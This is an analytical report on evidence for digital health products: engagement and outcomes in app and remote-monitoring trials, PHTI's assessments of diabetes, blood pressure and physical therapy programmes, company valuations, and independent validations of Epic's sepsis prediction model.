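*An Internet-Based Intervention for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Coorey, Peiris and colleagues, 2021) compared patients by how much they used the app. Of 451 people who started, 40% logged in during more than three different months, 47% did so in three or fewer, and 13% never returned after the training session. Frequent users were no more likely than the others to keep up their medication. They ate more fruit and fish and scored higher on a test of eHealth literacy, the ability to find and use health information online, but these differences were no longer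 significant once the researchers adjusted for scores at the start of the trial.

The frequent users already differed from the other users before they saw the app. Only 21% of them had no education beyond school, compared with 55% of those who never returned, and their eHealth literacy was higher. If measurement had begun after launch, their higher eHealth literacy would have looked like an effect of the app.

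Patients' opinions of the app were much more favourable than the trial's main result. Redfern and colleagues report that 61% of participants said they ate more healthily because of the app and 40% said it improved their mental health. Yet the app group did no better than the control group on lifestyle or quality of life, apart from physical activity. *Digital health interventions*, a commentary on the trial, asks whether randomised trials with traditional outcomes are the best way to judge such tools, given how much patients liked this one. It is reasonable to want trials to measure what patients value, but only a comparison between the groups shows whether the app added anything, because people in the control group may also have started eating better during the year.

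### Monitoring after sepsis

When a digital programme fails, low use is often given as the reason, and a recent trial of remote monitoring let researchers test that explanation. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for remote monitoring, and the number of beneficiaries using it rose tenfold between 2019 and 2022. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026) tested remote monitoring in 1,286 adults in Pennsylvania who had gone home after hospital treatment for sepsis or a serious chest infection. A predictive model had rated them all at moderate or high risk of readmission.

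The researchers randomly assigned 399 patients to usual care and 887 to one of four versions of monitoring. Twice a week, monitored patients received questions about their symptoms on a phone or other device, and worrying answers triggered an alert to a nurse. The versions differed in how many problems the questions covered and in whether the response team included nurse practitioners.

Only 60% of the patients offered monitoring enrolled, and those who enrolled answered 56% of their questionnaires. Staff responded to more than 94% of about 3,600 alerts. But monitoring did not help more patients stay at home. Over 90 days, 59% of monitored patients and 60% of usual-care patients spent every day alive and at home. About 7% of each group died.

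If low engagement had hidden a real benefit, monitoring should have worked better for people who were likely to enrol. Yende and colleagues found no clear sign that it did, and the result was much the same among only the patients who took part. Self-selection could bias that second analysis, but it would usually make a programme look better than it is, and the analysis still showed no benefit.

Age made more difference than engagement. Among patients aged 65 or over, 30% of the usual-care group went back into hospital, compared with 39% of those monitored by the team with nurse practitioners and 48% of those monitored by the team without them. Among younger patients, about 36% of the monitored groups and 45% of the usual-care group went back, though chance could explain that difference. Monitoring may therefore have harmed some patients and helped others even though the average effect was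 near zero, as could also have happened in the invented trial.

Yende and colleagues suggest that alerts may have led clinicians to send older patients back to hospital. Some of those patients may have needed to go, but the trial showed no sign that monitoring saved lives overall. The age comparison was one of ten the researchers had planned, so another trial should confirm the harm before anyone treats it as established. Usual care also included unusually good follow-up. Nurses phoned patients in the first week, and 79% of those whose records the researchers could check saw a primary care clinician within a month. Monitoring might help more where patients get less follow-up.

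### Mental health apps

Across 93 publicly available apps for mental health and well-being, only 3.3% of users were still opening the app after 30 days, according to a review cited in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*. Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, cite a review of unguided programmes in which use was about four times as high in trials as in the real world. They suggest that frequent human contact and extra assessments during trials may be the reason. A company's good trial result may therefore reflect a level of use that its customers never reach.

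Smith and colleagues convened an international group of researchers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness, who reached a consensus that the field has no agreed measures of engagement. Studies use "engagement", "adherence" and "usage" to mean different things, and in one set of 22 studies of depression programmes, only 13 reported usage figures. The group also found no clear evidence that increasing engagement improves outcomes. In another review, 9 of 14 studies of depression programmes found that people who engaged more did better, but people who keep using a programme may differ from those who stop, so this count doesn't establish that use caused the improvement.

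*Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, a 2025 meta-analysis of randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety, found a small but statistically significant link between greater use and better results. The link held across different measures of use, types of symptom and app features. But the trials randomly assigned only who received an app, not who kept using it. The link could therefore arise in the same way as the 6-point gap in the invented trial, and its small size suggests that any effect of use is also small.

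The apps do seem to help some people. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* reports another meta-analysis, of 176 randomised trials, which found that apps used without a therapist had small but significant benefits for depression and generalised anxiety, but no significant effect on panic symptoms. *Persuasive Systems Design Features of Smartphone Apps for Psychosis* cites similar evidence that apps can reduce symptoms of schizophrenia. These results are a better reason to recommend an app than any retention figure, because they come from comparing people who were offered an app with people who were not.

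How convincing a health app trial is depends on what the comparison group received. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised mental health products, describes the evidence as too mixed for broad conclusions about whether they work. Much of it comes from the products' makers or from researchers with financial ties to them. Many trials compared the product with a waiting list, usual treatment or a sham device rather than another treatment known to work. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can affect how they rate their symptoms, so an app can look better against a waiting list than against a convincing sham.

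### How much use is enough?

Most products probably need some minimum amount of use to work. Smith and colleagues call for research to establish this "target dose" for each product, since little has been done so far. The dose may be small. They cite one trial in which a very short online treatment for anxiety and depression worked about as well as a standard-length one, and another in which a single guided online session reduced intrusive memories of traumatic events at work. A company that judged either treatment by monthly active users would try to keep people using it after it had already worked.

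People also stop using an app for different reasons. Some find it useless or forget about it, while others recover, reach their goal or carry on with what they learned without it. Smith and colleagues call this last kind of departure "e-attainment". All of these people count as losses in a retention figure. To tell them apart, a company would have to contact people after they leave and ask about their health, which is harder than counting logins but much easier than running a long trial.

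Login counts can also understate use. In CONNECT, 52 of the 58 people who never returned to the website still chose to receive health tips by email or text for more than three months. One patient told staff that they seldom logged on but liked the tips because "they remind me to be good".

*Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* (2026) argues that many digital tools disappoint because their developers confuse screen time with impact. Its six-step framework, ENGAGE, treats clicks and message openings as "micro-engagement", which matters only if it leads to "macro-engagement", meaning healthier behaviour away from the screen. Developers would identify what different users need, catch their attention, guide them towards a change in behaviour, help them make it a habit, measure the results and adapt the product, partly with AI. Under this approach, a walking app would succeed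 if people walked more, even if they rarely opened it.

This is a better target than logins because it is closer to health, but it is still a proxy. In CONNECT, logins fell from 1,587 in the first month to 463 in the sixth, yet the app group still reported more physical activity than the control group at the end of the year. A developer who looked only at logins would have missed this difference. However, the patients reported their own activity and knew whether they had the app, so some may have overstated it. Average systolic blood pressure was almost identical in the two groups, at 136.3 and 136.4 mmHg. A developer who adopts ENGAGE would therefore still need a control group and would need to measure health as well as behaviour.

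## Have fast-growing digital health companies made their patients healthier?

Investors have put billions of dollars into digital health, but a company's funding is a poor guide to how well it has tested its products. In 2019, Safavi and colleagues examined the 20 best-funded private digital health companies in the United States. Few had studied patients with serious, costly conditions or measured effects on health, spending or access to care, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Digital Health Companies Have Minimal Impact on Disease Burden, Health Care Costs*. Most of their studies involved healthy people, who have little illness to reduce.

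*Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022) covered 224 companies that had raised a total of $8.2 billion. Each company's "clinical robustness" score was the total of its registered clinical trials and its regulatory filings with the FDA. Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored 0, and 45 (20%) scored 5 or more. Thirty-two of the companies that scored 0 claimed a specific health benefit on their websites.

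Differences in funding account for only 8% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.08). Day and colleagues report this as no correlation, but "weak" would be more accurate, since chance alone would rarely produce an R² that high among 224 companies.

The score measures effort, so a trial that found no benefit counts as much as one that found a large benefit. It also favours products that need FDA clearance, as Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*. They work for Included Health, which offers virtual care. They would also count accreditations, among other things, but an accreditation is further from patient outcomes than a trial is.

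Funding and research also diverge among companies that treat the same disease. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions* compares 16 of the best-funded companies working on type 2 diabetes. DarioHealth had raised $169 million and had no publications that met the paper's criteria, while Welldoc had raised $55 million and had six. Judging whether patients got healthier, however, requires knowing what such studies found and what they compared the product with.

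### Why high readings fall without treatment

Companies often report how much their members' readings have improved since they joined. Some of this improvement would usually have happened anyway, because of regression to the mean. When a programme selects people for an unusually high reading, their next reading tends to be closer to the average.

An HbA1c reading reflects a person's usual blood sugar, but also temporary influences such as a recent illness, a bad few months or laboratory error. People who happen to be above their usual level are more likely to qualify for a programme that requires a high reading. The expected size of the later fall is easy to calculate:

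expected next reading = population mean + reliability × (first reading − population mean)

Reliability is the share of variation in readings that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the population mean is 7.0%, the people who enrol have a reading of 9.0%, and reliability is 0.8. Their next reading will average 7.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 8.6%. The company could truthfully report a fall of 0.4 percentage points even if it had done nothing for them.

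If the company had instead selected people whose average over two readings was 9.0%, the reliability of that average would be about 0.89, and the expected fall would shrink to about 0.2 points. A randomised control group deals with the problem more completely, because its members' readings regress by the same amount. It also accounts for other reasons people improve, such as a doctor prescribing a new drug after a high reading.

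### Diabetes programmes

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) evaluates digital health products for the people who buy them. The Peterson Center on Healthcare launched it in 2023 with a $50 million commitment. PHTI's reviewers search for published studies, invite companies to submit their own, and rate each study's risk of bias. They prioritize studies that compare a product with usual care. They then estimate how the product would change an insurer's spending.

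The first assessment, PHTI's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), covered eight companies, including Omada, Virta and Teladoc, which owns the Livongo programme. The reviewers found 69 relevant articles, but only ten studies compared changes in HbA1c with usual care. HbA1c generally fell in the usual-care groups too. Programmes based on remote monitoring or coaching typically lowered it by a further 0.23 to 0.60 points. PHTI treats 0.5 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and most of the studies found a smaller one.

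The largest benefit from such a programme was in a study of 40 people starting insulin, whose HbA1c averaged 10.8% at the start. It fell by 3.2 points with the programme and 2.0 points with usual care, a large difference of 1.2 points. These products may do more for people with high blood sugar who are at a turning point in their treatment, but the evidence is weak because the study was small and followed people for only about three months.

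Virta, which coaches people through a very low-carbohydrate diet, did better still. Its participants' HbA1c fell by 1.3 points more than with usual care after one year and 1.2 points more after two. But they had chosen the diet, so they were probably unusually willing to keep to it. PHTI supported wider use of Virta but asked for randomised trials.

A randomised trial tested Livongo in 119 people. One group used it for six months and then returned to usual care, while the other did the reverse. HbA1c fell by about 0.4 points more with Livongo, a difference that chance could explain. PHTI adds that the benefit had disappeared by 12 months, but comparing the two groups then cannot show this, because both had used Livongo for six months and would have been equal even if the benefit had lasted.

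PHTI's estimate of spending starts from research in which each one-point fall in HbA1c went with a 1.7% fall in a person's total health costs. A commercially insured person with type 2 diabetes costs about $17,335 a year. For a coaching programme that lowers HbA1c by 0.37 points, the saving is:

$17,335 × 0.017 × 0.37 = $109 a year

The average programme costs $64 a month, or $768 a year. PHTI estimates a net increase in spending of $484, less than the simple difference of $659. This is apparently because the price often includes test strips that the insurer would otherwise buy separately.

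On these assumptions, a programme would have to lower HbA1c by about 2 points more than usual care to pay for itself. The highest doses of metformin, a standard diabetes drug, lower it by an average of only 1.09 points, so a product can help patients and still fail this test. In Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*, the founder of another health company asks why services must both improve health and cut costs when insurers pay extra for drugs that are only somewhat better than older treatments. This is a good objection to requiring savings, but it has no bearing on how much the products lower blood sugar.

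In another objection, Teladoc told Fierce Healthcare that members who joined with an HbA1c of 9% or more saw it fall by 2.9 points within three months, and that the reduction lasted five years. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain such a large fall by itself. But HbA1c fell by 2 points with usual care in the study of people starting insulin, and the members who stayed enrolled for five years may have been the ones who were doing well. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the 2.9-point fall Teladoc caused.

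Omada pointed out that only 30% of its members join with raised HbA1c, and that the others are working on goals such as weight or blood pressure. Average HbA1c could miss progress on those other goals. PHTI also looked at weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, and found no meaningful improvement over usual care from the coaching and monitoring programmes, although it had fewer studies of these outcomes. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, wanted PHTI to use studies of patients' actual medical spending instead of a model. Such studies would be useful if they accounted for differences between people who sign up and people who do not.

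The assessment seems to have affected buyers. Pearson (2026), in *It's Time to Evaluate What's New in Digital Diabetes Management*, writes that employers, health plans and health systems have since renegotiated their contracts. Pearson is PHTI's executive director, so the account is not neutral. Digital diabetes companies have still raised more than $1 billion since the assessment, according to HIT Consultant. Many products now include continuous glucose monitors and the newer weight-loss drugs. PHTI plans to publish a new evaluation in 2027.

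### Blood pressure programmes

The evidence on blood pressure was stronger, with 15 studies that compared a programme's effect on systolic pressure with that of usual care. All the products give patients a connected blood pressure cuff, and PHTI's *Digital Hypertension Management Solutions* (2024) divides them into three groups by who acts on the readings.

| What the programme does with the readings | Average fall in systolic pressure beyond usual care | Estimated effect on health spending |
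|---|---|---|
| Sends them to the patient's usual clinicians | 3.4 mmHg | Increases it |
| Has a dedicated care team adjust the patient's drugs | 7.1 mmHg | Increases it at first, with possible savings over a decade |
| Uses them to coach, teach and remind the patient | 1.0 mmHg | Increases it |

Only the programmes that adjust patients' drugs lowered blood pressure by more than PHTI's threshold of 5 mmHg. In the drug trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, a reduction of that size cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. This makes sense, since much of the reduction in blood pressure comes from drugs, and a reading helps only if someone responds to it. PHTI supported wider use of these programmes even though they cost insurers more in the first three years.

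The coaching programmes show how misleading before-and-after results can be. In studies without a comparison group, systolic pressure fell by an average of 9.5 mmHg over six months. In controlled studies, it fell by 9.9 mmHg among people who used the programmes, but it fell nearly as much among people receiving usual care, so the programmes added only about 1 mmHg.

Hello Heart, one of the companies in this group, objected that its data showed blood pressure falls of 16 to 21 mmHg. It told Fierce Healthcare (*Remote monitoring for hypertension has little value without medication management*) that a comparison group was not feasible and not the industry standard. Pearson replied that some company studies counted only people who had opted in, or only those who had finished the programme, which would make the effects look very large.

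Hello Heart is right, however, to question the source of the 1 mmHg figure. None of the five coaching companies in the assessment had compared its programme's effect on systolic pressure with that of usual care, so PHTI relied on trials of other programmes. Several of those trials were small and took place in communities with poor access to care. The two best trials found differences of only 0.2 and 0.3 mmHg. Hello Heart's app might do better than the programmes in those trials, but a fall of 16 mmHg without a comparison group is not evidence that it does.

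### Joint and muscle pain

PHTI judged online physical therapy much more favourably. Its *Virtual Musculoskeletal Solutions* (2024) found that people who used these programmes generally had less pain and moved better than people who received usual care without physical therapy. Programmes guided by a physical therapist worked about as well as in-person therapy. Apps with little therapist involvement reduced pain, but there was no good evidence that they improved function as much as in-person therapy.

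These findings are less certain than the verdict might suggest. PHTI rated 75% of the articles it could assess as having a high risk of bias, and none as low. Patients also reported their own pain and usually knew which treatment they had received. Only four studies compared pain after virtual and in-person therapy. The largest had 140 participants, and none lasted more than 12 weeks. Small studies can miss a real difference, so "comparable" here means researchers have not found either treatment to be worse.

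The estimated savings depend on people using the programme instead of visiting a physical therapist. PHTI estimates that insurers would save about $4.4 million for every million people they cover if a quarter of people who see a therapist for lower back pain switched to a programme costing $995 a year. If the programme mainly attracted people who would not have seen a therapist, its price would be an extra cost, though fewer operations and scans might offset some of it. Those people might also benefit most, because they would otherwise have had no physical therapy.

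Pearson says in Fierce Healthcare's *Digital physical therapy solutions can improve patient outcomes* that joint pain programmes did better than diabetes programmes partly because virtual physical therapy can replace some existing care, while the diabetes products add to it. Physical therapy was also already known to work, so the companies only had to deliver it in a new way.

### What Omada's and Hinge's customers pay for

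Omada and Hinge both bill their customers only for people who take part, and Hinge's newer contracts tie the bill to how much those people use the programme. This is fairer to employers than a flat fee for every employee, because they don't pay for people who ignore the product. But it rewards the companies for use, which is a poor guide to how much patients benefit.

Nearly half of purchasers also use contracts that tie payment to results, according to PHTI's *2025 State of Digital Health Purchasing* (2025), and the measures include engagement and cost as well as health. Teladoc says it puts all of its programme fees at risk. How much these contracts protect purchasers depends on how they measure success. If an employer paid a bonus for a 0.4-point fall in HbA1c among members who join with a reading of 9.0%, the company in the example above would earn it through regression to the mean alone.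 PHTI found that few purchasers are fully satisfied with their contracts and that, among other improvements, they want a better method for deciding how much of a change to attribute to the product.

Hinge had raised $828 million by the time of PHTI's assessment, more than any other company assessed. It raised $300 million of this in early 2021, after tripling its customers and quadrupling its revenue in the previous year, according to the American Hospital Association's *2 Ways Cash-Rich Digital Health Startups Will Reshape Care and Wellness*. Hinge has also done more research than most. PHTI found five studies comparing it with usual care. All five showed a greater reduction in pain with Hinge, although four had a high risk of bias. The largest followed 4,370 people for a year and found no advantage in physical function.

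None of those studies compared Hinge with in-person therapy. The comparisons for therapist-guided programmes came mostly from Sword Health, a competitor that had raised $325 million. PHTI assumed that similar products would perform similarly, an assumption that Hello Heart complained about but that benefited Hinge.

Hinge also claims reductions in surgery, including 56% fewer spinal fusions and 73% fewer knee replacements, according to PT Products' *Hinge Health Releases 2025 State of MSK Care Report*. If true, these would be major benefits for patients and insurers. But people who sign up for months of exercises may already be hoping to avoid an operation, so comparing them with people who did not sign up could exaggerate the effect, even if both groups had equally severe pain.

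Employers have better grounds for expecting a benefit from Omada's programme when they buy it to prevent diabetes than when they buy it to treat diabetes. For type 2 diabetes, PHTI found one relevant trial, which had no comparison group. HbA1c fell by 0.8 points among its participants, who were volunteers from an online health community. Much of Omada's other research concerns prediabetes, which PHTI did not assess. In one such study, a randomised trial of 599 adults, the programme produced more weight loss and a slightly larger fall in HbA1c than a diabetes prevention class did.

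### Livongo, Pear and Woebot

Livongo grew quickly by selling employers a connected glucose meter with coaching. By mid-2020 it had more than 410,000 members with diabetes, about twice as many as a year earlier. In August 2020 Teladoc agreed to buy it for $18.5 billion, or about $45,000 for each of those members. PHTI later estimated that such programmes cost $64 a month. At that rate, $45,000 equals almost 60 years of fees, so Teladoc was mostly paying for the growth it expected.

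In 2022 Teladoc wrote down its goodwill by $13.4 billion. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets, and most of Teladoc's came from buying Livongo in 2020. The write-down followed a collapse in Teladoc's share price as investors turned away from fast-growing technology companies. Neither the purchase price nor the write-down measured whether Livongo helped patients. The small randomised trial of Livongo came out in 2021, after the sale, and its results can't explain the high valuation in 2020 or the much lower one in 2022.

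Pear Therapeutics had better evidence than most digital health companies, but it went bankrupt. Its first product, reSET, was an app that clinicians prescribed to people with drug or alcohol problems. The FDA authorised it in 2017 after reviewing a 12-week randomised trial. Among 399 patients whose main problem was not opioids, 40.3% of those who used reSET stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those who received standard treatment alone. The trial was short and patients knew which treatment they were getting, but the difference was large, and abstinence matters to patients.

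Pear persuaded doctors to prescribe its products but struggled to get paid for them. In 2022 clinicians wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions. Patients filled about half, and Pear received payment for 41% of those, or roughly 9,000. Many insurers did not cover this kind of product. Judged only by the number of prescriptions, Pear would have seemed to be doing well. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and buyers paid about $6 million for its assets.

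Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies that people had written in advance. In a 2017 randomised trial of 70 students, symptoms of depression fell more among those who talked to it for two weeks than among those given an e-book, but anxiety did not differ between the groups. The trial was too short to show a lasting benefit, and Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, was one of the researchers. About 1.5 million people had used the app by the time the company closed it in June 2025.

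Darcy attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing Woebot as a treatment. The FDA had also not decided how to regulate the newer language models the company wanted to use. People could already discuss their depression with general-purpose chatbots, which do not need authorisation unless their makers market them as treatments.

Companies with weaker evidence have also failed, including Babylon, the British maker of a symptom checker, so we can infer little from a bankruptcy about whether the product worked. But Pear and Woebot had each tested their products against a comparison group, and neither found a way to profit from that testing.

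## How accurate were the sepsis prediction tools that hospitals adopted?

The Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of US hospitals before independent researchers had properly tested it. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to hospitals, had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The model comes as part of that software, so hospitals could add it more easily than another company's product.

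### From a medical record to an alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

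The early signs of sepsis are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care. A tool could therefore save lives if it flagged patients before their doctors suspected sepsis, but an alert is much less useful after treatment has started.

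Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, using medical record data such as age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. The penalty keeps the weights small, which reduces the effect of quirks in the development data. Epic developed version 1 with records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

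Each hospital chooses the threshold at which the software alerts a nurse or doctor. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

Epic told customers that its sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The researchers found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

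At a threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to check eight patients to find one case. If they rechecked a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

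The researchers also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. They called antibiotics timely if patients received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway. We can use that figure to fill in the rest of this table.

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
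|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Doctors treated about 66% of the patients with sepsis on time, twice the share that the model flagged. The alerts could have made the most difference to the 183 flagged patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

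News coverage often misreported this figure. For example, Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model found only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. The table suggests that it found about 21% of them (183 of 867), if late antibiotics count as a miss. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair reading, but staff would have received about 38 alerts for each of those patients, even counting only one alert per hospitalisation.

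### How a model can follow doctors' suspicions

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the training label, the recorded quantity a model is trained to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

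If doctors never recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital would not have billed for it, and the patient would have entered the training data as someone without sepsis. Flagging such patients would have counted as an error in training, although they most need an alert.

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can cause a problem called label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the order raises the patient's score above the threshold, and at 3 pm the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 3 pm will credit the model with a 45-minute warning, even though the doctor acted before the alert.

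In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how version 1's accuracy changed with which scores were counted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, and patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. They calculated accuracy three times, each time with a stricter limit on which scores counted. The strictest limit included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders could mean that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

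| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The alerts in the last row were right about as often as picking patients at random would have been, since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition.

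Antibiotic orders only partly explain the drop in accuracy, because less information is available early in a hospital stay. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from clinicians. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the definition to 0.51 before the first order. Version 1's AUROC fell further, as expected if it relied partly on doctors' orders, but the simple model was hardly useful at that stage either.

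The strict test may somewhat understate the tool's accuracy. Clinicians also order blood cultures and lactate tests for other reasons, so an order does not prove that they suspected sepsis. The researchers also used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and patients whose doctors acted within an hour had little time to reach a high score. These problems might explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5, but their effect would have to be very large to explain the gap between 0.47 and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

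### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms.

At an alert threshold of six, Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital was using it for real alerts. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts, but the model would miss even more cases. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

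A better defence of Epic's figure is that it depends on how sepsis is defined. According to the University of Michigan, Singh's view is that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients. Dutta and colleagues mention another study of version 1, in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. So others can reproduce Epic's figure if they count sepsis roughly as Epic did. The figure would still have misled a hospital that wanted to find unrecognised cases.

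Epic's model also performed poorly outside Michigan, although its accuracy varied a lot between hospitals. In two county emergency departments in Texas, version 1 of the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at the hospitals that most need a warning system, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

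A hospital without the model would probably use a simpler tool, so the model should also be compared with those tools. One is SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its own early analysis found that the model identified about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS did. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes an independent study in which the model was more accurate than the simpler tools at high thresholds, but gave later warnings and missed more cases.

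### Version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Several changes addressed the problems that researchers had found. Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it (STAT, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

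Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that a fast pulse is more worrying when blood pressure is also low.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency department visits, at four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

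| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%.

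It also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, across the four systems. That is enough time to examine a patient and start treatment, but the study did not test whether fewer patients died.

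One weakness of version 2 is that its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the results of a complete blood count, a routine test, are available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore those scores, so their 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. With them included, the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of cases (60% of the remaining 70%). Many of the excluded patients were presumably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert.

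The sepsis label is also still imperfect. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. A correct alert for a patient whose sepsis went untreated would therefore count as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make it count as correct. This problem is probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after hospitals introduced version 2, and Dutta and colleagues found good accuracy when clinicians could not see the scores.

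Many hospitals were slow to switch to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 health care organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, about three years after version 2 came out and four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A count of hospitals with "an Epic sepsis model" would have combined two products of very different quality.

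### What the alerts look like per 1,000 encounters

Most alerts are still wrong with version 2. In the Michigan analysis, 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of these, or about 25. Its specificity was 83%, meaning that it also flagged 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or about 163.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 25 | 16 | 41 |
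| No sepsis | 163 | 796 | 959 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how staff respond to alerts. If a nurse spends five minutes checking each flagged patient, the false alarms take about 14 hours per 1,000 encounters. That could be well worth it if several of the 25 patients get treatment sooner. But if doctors give antibiotics after every alert, 163 people could receive drugs they may not need. Some of the 25 would have been treated just as quickly without an alert, so fewer than 25 benefit from the tool.

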